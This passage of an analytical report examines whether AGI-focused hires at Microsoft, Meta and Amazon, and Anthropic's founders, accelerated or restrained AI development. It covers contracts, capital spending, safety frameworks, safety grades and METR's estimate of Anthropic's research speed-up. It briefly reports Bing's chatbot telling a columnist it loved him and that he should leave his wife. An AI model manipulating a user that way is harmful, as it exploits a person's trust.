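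The clause resembled DeepMind's agreement with Google but improved on it by letting OpenAI's board declare that AGI had arrived without waiting for Microsoft to admit it. Because OpenAI would gain from the declaration, Microsoft had good reason to worry that the board would make it too early.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Its founders had written the AGI clause to keep the technology away from investors, but under this definition the clause could not take effect until the earliest investors' maximum profits were within reach.

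In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. They reached an agreement on 28 October. Under the terms OpenAI announced, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, including models built after AGI. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

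OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the contract again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Under the terms Microsoft published, OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

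The clause lasted almost seven years and nobody invoked it. It did stop Microsoft from trying to build AGI independently until October 2025. But Microsoft was paying OpenAI to build it, so the clause probably did more to protect OpenAI from a competitor than to slow anyone down.

### Bing

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a Microsoft vice-president told the company's ethics and society team that Scott and Nadella were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft laid off the team's remaining members the following March.

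On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine running on an early form of GPT-4. Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. A finance executive told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Within ten days Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

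In this episode the believers were more careful than the company that funded them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing before training it further. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested the model on users in India without waiting for the board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

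Bing is a fairly clear case of a commercial firm taking a model from believers and releasing it faster than they advised. OpenAI's caution is less convincing, though, because it had rushed out ChatGPT ten weeks earlier. Microsoft didn't get much from the faster release, as Bing gained little market share over the following year.

### Suleyman's two jobs

During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, Nadella offered to hire its staff. In March 2024 he hired believers from another company, Inflection AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had started Inflection, joined Microsoft with his chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology.

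Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, had recently published *The Coming Wave*, a book arguing that the world must contain AI and synthetic biology but might well fail to. Nadella hired him to run Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser at Microsoft, and for about a year and a half showed little sign of wanting more than a better chat assistant. In February 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was whether the world economy grew by something like 10 percent a year.

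On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build superintelligence. The timing suggests that the contract mattered more than his arrival, because he had been at Microsoft for 20 months but free to pursue AGI there for only nine days. He called the aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that would serve particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, and stay under human control. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI. In March 2026 Nadella gave Copilot to another executive so that Suleyman could concentrate on models.

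In practice the team's purpose has been to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. Ali Farhadi, who previously ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, leads it day to day. In an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, with models that Microsoft would tune for specific industries.

That mission is far from complete. In the year to June 2026 Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, estimates Microsoft's total AI revenue that year at $34 billion, which would make OpenAI's share about 70 percent. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, treats this as a serious risk. The $34 billion is extrapolated from a growth rate, and the $24.1 billion combines Microsoft's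 share of OpenAI's revenue with what OpenAI pays to rent Microsoft's computers. Even so, most of Microsoft's AI revenue seems to come from OpenAI, a company of believers.

The technical work has gone better. In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion for any given piece of text. It is a base model, meaning it comes from the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a program learns patterns from huge amounts of text. Suleyman told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to a Business Insider report relayed in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Microsoft released seven smaller models in June, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced another batch in November.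 Sweezy (2026) writes in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that the revised contract lets Microsoft compete with OpenAI.

Suleyman has kept warning about the technology. In September his division opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability and said it made him "really, really nervous". Abhijith (2026) points out in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft was at the same time racing to build the most advanced models and putting AI agents into Windows 11. The code could eventually limit how Microsoft's models behave. So far, though Suleyman says he dislikes the race, the clearest result of hiring him is that Microsoft has become another developer of large models.

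### Meta under LeCun

Yann LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013, weeks before Google bought DeepMind, which Facebook had also tried to buy. He had helped invent the type of neural network that made image recognition work, and he insisted on keeping his post at New York University and on publishing his group's research. The Facebook AI Research laboratory (FAIR) became one of the most open in the industry. It gave away its PyTorch software, which is now the standard tool for building neural networks. LeCun stopped managing the laboratory in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist.

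He was only partly a sceptic. He has always wanted to build machines as intelligent as people and thinks that somebody will, but he expected it to take longer than the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic did. He thought language models would never reach that level, because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He wanted systems that learn by watching video and predicting what will happen next. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

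These opinions made open release easy to defend. If language models are useful but limited, publishing one gives nobody a dangerous weapon, and it stops a few companies from controlling everyone's access to information. Meta released its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and it leaked within about a week. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with few restrictions on commercial use.

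LeCun's influence on this policy is easy to overstate. A separate product group built the later Llama models, and Zuckerberg had business reasons of his own. In a July 2024 essay he wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that he never again wanted to depend on a rival's platform as Meta depended on Apple's. He had also told Patel in April that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made it irresponsible.

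Zuckerberg had also adopted the believers' goal. In January 2024, while LeCun was still his chief scientist, he announced that Meta would build "general intelligence" and release it openly. He said the company would own about 350,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips by the end of the year.

### Meta's superintelligence hires

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed developers, and Zuckerberg personally began recruiting. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever refused, so Meta hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. It also hired about a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman complained that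 Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Three months before Meta hired him, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. The paper warned that a country racing for superintelligence might provoke its rivals into sabotage, and argued against a government crash programme to build it. Wang then went to work on a private programme with the same goal. The motives of most of the other hires are hard to judge, because choosing a job that pays tens of millions of dollars reveals very little about what a person thinks of AGI.

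Zuckerberg put all of this into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would give everyone a personal one, but that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun, whose laboratory had become a smaller part of a division run by Wang, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company that would build his alternative to language models.

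The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta did not let people download it. Version 1.1 followed in July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covers it alongside new models from OpenAI and xAI's successor. Meta had done the most to make powerful models freely available in the West, and now it was developing closed ones. By the usual measure, these tighter limits on its best systems count as tempering. Safety may be part of the reason, but Meta was also spending far more on each model than in 2023, and giving away something so expensive would have been harder to explain to shareholders.

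The timing of Meta's spending increases does not suggest that the new hires caused them, though spending is where people usually look for their effect. Meta's capital spending was about $28 billion in 2023 and $39 billion in 2024. In January 2025 it forecast $60–65 billion for the year, and in April it raised the range to $64–72 billion. Wang arrived in June, and Meta ended the year at $72 billion, the top of the range it had set before hiring him.

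The newcomers more plausibly caused some of the increase in 2026, when Meta forecast in January that it would spend $115–135 billion over the year. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta spent nearly twice as much in the third quarter as a year earlier. Its profit was $9.86 billion, almost 50 percent below what investors expected, mostly because of an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all the US states. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta plans a new class of shares without votes, which would raise cash and protect Zuckerberg's control. He can decide how much Meta spends and can overrule Wang and his colleagues about everything else.

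### Amazon's AGI group

Amazon had an artificial general intelligence (AGI) group before it had many people known for wanting AGI. In the summer of 2023, chief executive Andy Jassy asked Rohit Prasad, who had been head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa, to build the company's most ambitious language models and report directly to him. Prasad became head scientist for AGI.

Adept's leaders joined this group in June 2024, when Amazon hired several of the start-up's founders and much of its staff, and licensed its technology. Adept built agents to operate ordinary software. Its chief executive, David Luan, who was among those hired, had been a vice-president at OpenAI. In December Amazon opened a laboratory in San Francisco under Luan, and in March 2025 the laboratory released Nova Act, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

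Luan defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they wanted on a computer. That is a reasonable goal for a company selling agents to businesses, but it is much narrower than what Shane Legg or Altman means by the term. It does not require a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, though it might lead to one.

In December 2025 Jassy put the group under Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the cloud business, who also took charge of Amazon's work on chips and quantum computing. Prasad left, and Luan followed early in 2026.

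In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, on top of its stake in Anthropic. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon had paid in full by the end of July and held about 5 percent of OpenAI. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, mostly for its cloud business and generative AI, up from $83 billion in 2024. According to 陆, Jassy told investors that no single model would dominate and that one advantage of Amazon's own models is control over costs.

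This is the strategy of a company that rents out computers and wants every AI developer as a customer. It would make sense even if AGI were 50 years away. Amazon renamed a research group and hired some able people to work in it, but there is little sign that they changed the company's goals. The believers who mattered most to Amazon were at Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed enormous numbers of computers.

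### Grading the firms on safety

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI in February 2025. They and 13 other developers had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul the previous May. So hiring Luan and Suleyman had little influence on the frameworks, and hiring Wang had none, since he had not yet joined Meta. The idea came from believers at Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023.

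The most systematic comparison of what developers do about safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It uses evidence collected up to 3 June to assess nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether staff can safely report concerns. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards and choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

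| Company | Summer 2026 grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon because it mainly grades companies that have built the most capable models, and neither firm's own models qualified. It judged capability partly from a public leaderboard in April. A second comparison, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), covers Amazon and Meta but not Microsoft. Microsoft is one of the world's largest suppliers of AI, but neither comparison includes it because for years it mostly sold another company's model.

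Meta's safety scores allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Meta scored 1.06 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July of that year, just after the superintelligence hires. A year later it scored 1.32 and had risen to fourth place, partly because xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute had slightly changed the indicators and the panel between editions, so Meta's gain could be partly noise. But the reviewers did find that Meta had published a more detailed framework, tested its models more thoroughly, and begun to engage with the risk of losing control of AI.

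But the new framework was also weaker on the most important point. In February 2025, under the sceptics, Meta had promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk of catastrophe that the company could not reduce. Under the believers, it dropped that promise. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Meta and Google DeepMind had both "voided those commitments entirely". The reviewers also complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds for action and that its board had no power over releases, and they gave it an F in existential safety.

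These grades are only a rough guide. Companies control most of the evidence, so the index partly measures how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit it, so companies trying to build it will score poorly on that indicator.

Companies founded by believers are not always safer. Believers founded all three of the top companies, but Musk, who feared AI earlier and more publicly than almost any other businessman, founded xAI, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he did not know whether the top three did better because they were American or because they were the richest and had been at it longest.

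### Before and after

The table shows the four measures. Microsoft's first spending figure is for the year to June 2019, and Amazon's figures include warehouses as well as data centres.

| Measure | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | 2019: catch up with Google. 2026: "humanist superintelligence" and less reliance on OpenAI | 2024: general intelligence, openly released. 2025 onwards: personal superintelligence | 2023: an AGI group. 2026: a choice of many models, with its own to control costs |
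| Capital spending | $14 billion in 2019; $175 billion expected in 2026 | $39 billion in 2024; $115–135 billion forecast for 2026 | $83 billion in 2024; about $220 billion expected in 2026 |
| Release policy | Sold OpenAI's models from 2021; now also releases its own | Free downloads until 2025; closed Muse models from 2026 | Sells other developers' models alongside its own |
| Safety framework | First published in February 2025; consultation on a code of conduct in 2026 | February 2025, with a promise to halt; later more detailed, without the promise | First published in February 2025 |

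Amazon's spending grew by a factor of about 2.7 between 2024 and 2026, and Meta's by about 3 or 3.5. During that time, Amazon lost the leaders of its AGI group, while Meta was paying more for researchers than any company ever had. If the hires had been driving the budgets, the gap in spending growth should have been much wider.

### Did the chief executives move first?

At each firm, the chief executive had become more ambitious about AI before the believers arrived. At Microsoft, Nadella wanted the OpenAI deal before Scott's email explained it to the finance chief, and he was already competing hard with Google when he hired Suleyman. At Amazon, Jassy set up the AGI group about a year before he hired Luan. At Meta, Zuckerberg announced that the company would build general intelligence 17 months before he hired Wang. He then set a budget and looked for people who could use it better than the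 team that had produced Llama 4.

The dates are good evidence against the idea that believers joined cautious firms and talked them into pursuing AGI. They are weaker evidence that believers had no influence, because people can persuade a chief executive without working for him. Altman pitched OpenAI to Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in 2018, a year before Microsoft invested. In 2019 Scott worried that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were aiming higher than Microsoft, so believers at other companies had already changed his idea of how much ambition was normal. ChatGPT, which Microsoft had helped to fund, led Jassy and Zuckerberg to reorganise their AI teams in 2023.

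Hiring believers mostly gives a chief executive the ability to carry out an ambition he already has. Microsoft can now train large models, which it could not do well in 2019, and Meta has returned to the top tier after Llama 4. These gains speed up both firms and probably their rivals. Zuckerberg's hiring raised the cost of keeping up for every other laboratory within weeks. When Meta took several researchers from OpenAI in June 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home. He said the company was "recalibrating" its pay, according to Wired.

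There is no comparable example of restraint. Suleyman has often described the dangers in public, and Wang did so in print before he took the job. Neither has publicly delayed a model on those grounds, and either could probably do little if Nadella or Zuckerberg disagreed. DeepMind's founders demanded conditions before selling, but nobody has reported that Suleyman, Luan or Wang asked for any.

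## Did Anthropic's founders slow the field down or speed it up?

Suleyman and Wang work for chief executives who can overrule them. Anthropic's founders had no one above them when they started the company in 2021, so its record is good evidence of what believers do when they are in charge. But several of them had already changed the field by leading the work at OpenAI that made language models much larger.

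### Scaling as a safety project

Dario Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016. That year he and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, were lead authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how learning systems might do harm by accident. He became OpenAI's vice-president of research. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations event introduced him as someone who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He worked on those models partly because of his interest in safety.

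In 2017 one of Amodei's teams and researchers at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published a way to teach a program goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the first then practised to get high scores from the second. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the first program did, and it learned to do backflips in a simulation.

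Amodei wanted to try the method on a system that could discuss human values. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he thought GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, was too limited for this, so he worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train bigger ones. The method, a safety technique now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT and made language models much easier to sell.

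In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, all future founders of Anthropic, published a paper with several colleagues on what they called scaling laws. They measured a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as the model, its training text and its computing power grew. The loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, so ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 percent. The trend held over the whole range they tested. Models that predicted text even slightly better also became better at translating, summarising and answering questions. Anyone with enough money to train a larger model could now estimate in advance how much it would improve.

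Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its researchers would have time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, and he wanted to use all of them for one model, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model.

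The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its lead to itself, but OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 and began selling access to the model in June 2020. According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computers for one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. GPT-3 did not start the spending race on its own, but it showed researchers at several other laboratories what to ask their managers for. By this report's definitions, GPT-3 was a clear case of intensifying ambitions, and safety was one of the motives behind it.

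### Why they left OpenAI

Hao reports that Amodei and others complained about Altman to individual members of OpenAI's board. They thought he had settled the Microsoft deal and the sale of GPT-3 in advance, and had let objectors believe they still had a say. Anthropic's staff have usually described the split from OpenAI as a disagreement about safety. Hao thinks it was also about power, because Amodei wanted to direct the technology according to his own values. Amodei has said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

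The scaling laws also affected when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. If each generation of models cost far more than the last, a group that waited could never afford to catch up. One of those who left told Hao they were "on a clock". So people who thought OpenAI was too careless hurried to found a competitor. Altman had made a similar case to Musk in 2015, when the developer they distrusted was Google.

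### A race to the top

The founders' theory is that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole field safer. Amodei restates it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. He argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that if careful people don't build it, humanity will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will get it first. Anthropic looked for a "middle way", in which it would build carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top.

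Under this theory, researchers need powerful models to study, since weak ones cannot deceive anybody or carry out a cyberattack. Powerful models are expensive to build, so Anthropic has to sell them. If it succeeds while taking precautions, customers, recruits and legislators may start to expect the same precautions from its rivals. "We're not trying to say we're the good guys," Amodei told *Time* in 2024; he wanted to make it possible for every company to be one.

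But all of this works only near the frontier. A company that falls behind has weaker models to study and less influence over its rivals. Anthropic therefore has a reason to match every advance its rivals make, and they have a reason to match Anthropic's. OpenAI had committed in its Charter to being at the cutting edge for much the same reason.

Separating limits on building from limits on use helps to test the theory. Limits on building determine whether and when a company trains a more capable model, while limits on use determine what customers may do with a finished one. A limit on use can prevent a particular harm, but only a limit on building can directly slow the growth of AI's abilities. The timing of a model's release falls in between, because a release shows rivals what is possible and brings in money for the next model.

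### Keeping Claude private

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It kept the model for its own safety research and released Claude to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic said that month that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had waited until Claude was closer to what the public already had.

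The best evidence of tempered ambition in Anthropic's early years is that the company had a working chatbot more than six months before ChatGPT came out and did not release it. It gave up a valuable chance to be first, and ChatGPT became the household name instead of Claude. Amodei later told *Time* that he suspected it had been the right decision, though he didn't think it was clear-cut.

Anthropic's decision to withhold its chatbot slowed the field by only a few months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Even an unreleased model can influence rivals if they know or guess that it exists. Anthropic also kept building in the meantime, so it delayed only the release.

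A month after Claude came out, TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic was showing to investors. The company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic had not used this language about racing with the safety researchers who had supported it.

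### The safety framework and its copies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework by a large developer. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would test for such abilities as it scaled up, and it promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready, which on paper was a real limit on development.

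Other developers followed Anthropic in adopting scaling policies within two years. The British government helped by asking leading companies to describe their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Critics and supporters agree that Anthropic's lobbying had made officials familiar with the idea of such policies.

| Developer | First framework | Original limit on building | What happened to it |
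|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | Removed the unilateral promise in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Stop developing a model that still rates as a "critical" risk after safeguards | Since April 2025, may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Put release or development on hold, or take other precautions | Dropped by mid-2026 |
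| Meta | February 2025 | Stop developing a model with a critical risk that it cannot reduce | Dropped by mid-2026 |

The rivals copied the form of Anthropic's framework quite closely. All four companies named dangerous abilities, tested for them and tied safeguards to the results. This supports the race-to-the-top argument, because none of them published anything similar in 2022. The idea has also lasted even though its creators have become less enthusiastic about it, since California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish such frameworks.

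The rivals also loosened their promises to stop, as Anthropic eventually did. No company is publicly known to have paused a training run under any of these frameworks. Anthropic's policy did change its safeguards. In May 2025, the company applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters against help with biological weapons. But Anthropic had originally promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3, and it had not publicly done so. When a journalist asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

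### Money and the frontier

Anthropic's early investors were mostly people who worried about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind. Anthropic soon needed more money. Amazon invested a total of $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, Google also invested billions, and both supplied the chips and data centres for Claude. The deals gave both firms a frontier model to sell to their cloud customers and another reason to build data centres.

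Anthropic's products went from matching those of its rivals to leading them. In 2023 Claude was the first widely available chatbot that could read about 75,000 words at once. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became a favourite of programmers, and that October Anthropic was the first large developer to release a model that operated a computer by itself. The company's early promise to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities was vague enough to permit all of this. Coding and agents became the field's main contest, and Google had to reorganise in 2026 to catch up. Rivals did follow Anthropic, but more on capabilities than on safety.

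Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures in 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and noted that more revenue means more money for computing power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

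Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, and investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as the company offered. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic. Much of it will presumably pay for computing power, the company's largest cost. The sale also makes it harder for Anthropic to hold back, since a long pause in development would now cost public shareholders a great deal.

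### Two decisions in one week

In the last week of February 2026 Anthropic removed a limit on building and defended two limits on use.

The revised scaling policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause training regardless of what other companies did. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take and promised to publish regular risk reports.

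The argument has some merit. If the most careful of several equal competitors stops, it falls behind while the others carry on. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, acknowledged this in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, but described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

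Anthropic already had plenty of competitors in 2023, when it made the promise to pause that it dropped in 2026. Such a promise matters most when pausing would put a company at a serious disadvantage. Two months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI dropped its Charter's promise to stop competing. Believers in transformative AI wrote both promises, and both companies dropped them once keeping them might have hurt the business.

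The Pentagon dispute went differently. Anthropic was willing to do military work. In November 2024 it had agreed with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and in July 2025 it took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed course. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) quotes the institute's chair, Tegmark, as saying "Boy oh boy has that changed".

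Anthropic still barred the government from using Claude for two purposes, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Amodei refused. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors as well as to the military.

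Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October.

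If the appeals ruling stands, it will weaken the case for limits on use in general. Under its reasoning, a supplier that can still enforce conditions on a model after selling it looks like a danger to the buyer. Any company that wants military business would then have a reason to give up that control, as Google did when it accepted a contract without a veto.

The refusal is still the strongest evidence of restraint by believers at any of these firms. Anthropic kept a written limit when a powerful customer demanded its removal, and it was publicly penalized. But it could afford the penalty. The whole $200 million contract was worth less than 1 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and growth in its other business more than made up for the loss.

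Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal, so the military lost one supplier but kept access to the technology. The refusal may have helped get the same two uses mentioned in Google's contract, though the wording is probably not binding and protests by Google's own staff may have mattered as much. None of this affected how fast anyone built the next model.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

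The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI systems can do and helped develop the idea of scaling policies, has made the most direct attempt to measure Anthropic's speed. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed some 15 employees and took no payment apart from free use of Claude.

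METR estimated that after October 2025 Anthropic improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the estimate might have come out lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

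METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it is hard to know how far the result extends to messier work.

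METR saw much that outsiders never see, including training data on computing power, forecasts for a future model and the benchmark scores of unreleased ones. These scores matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, somebody who looked only at public models could think that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. But METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the internal systems or the unreleased models, and they could not publish much of what they saw. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

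That reason is consistent with the founders' old worry about publishing methods, and the scaling-laws paper shows why they might have come to worry. Any company would also want to keep its methods from competitors. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so readers have to trust METR about it. Some of the best evidence for deciding whether to slow the field is now in a document that governments cannot read in full.

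Anthropic's policy has a threshold for acceleration of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

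METR's estimate does not settle whether the founders slowed the field down or sped it up, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, and other laboratories may have sped up by a similar amount for similar reasons. But the estimate does make it harder for Anthropic to present itself mainly as a careful follower that stays near the frontier to study it.

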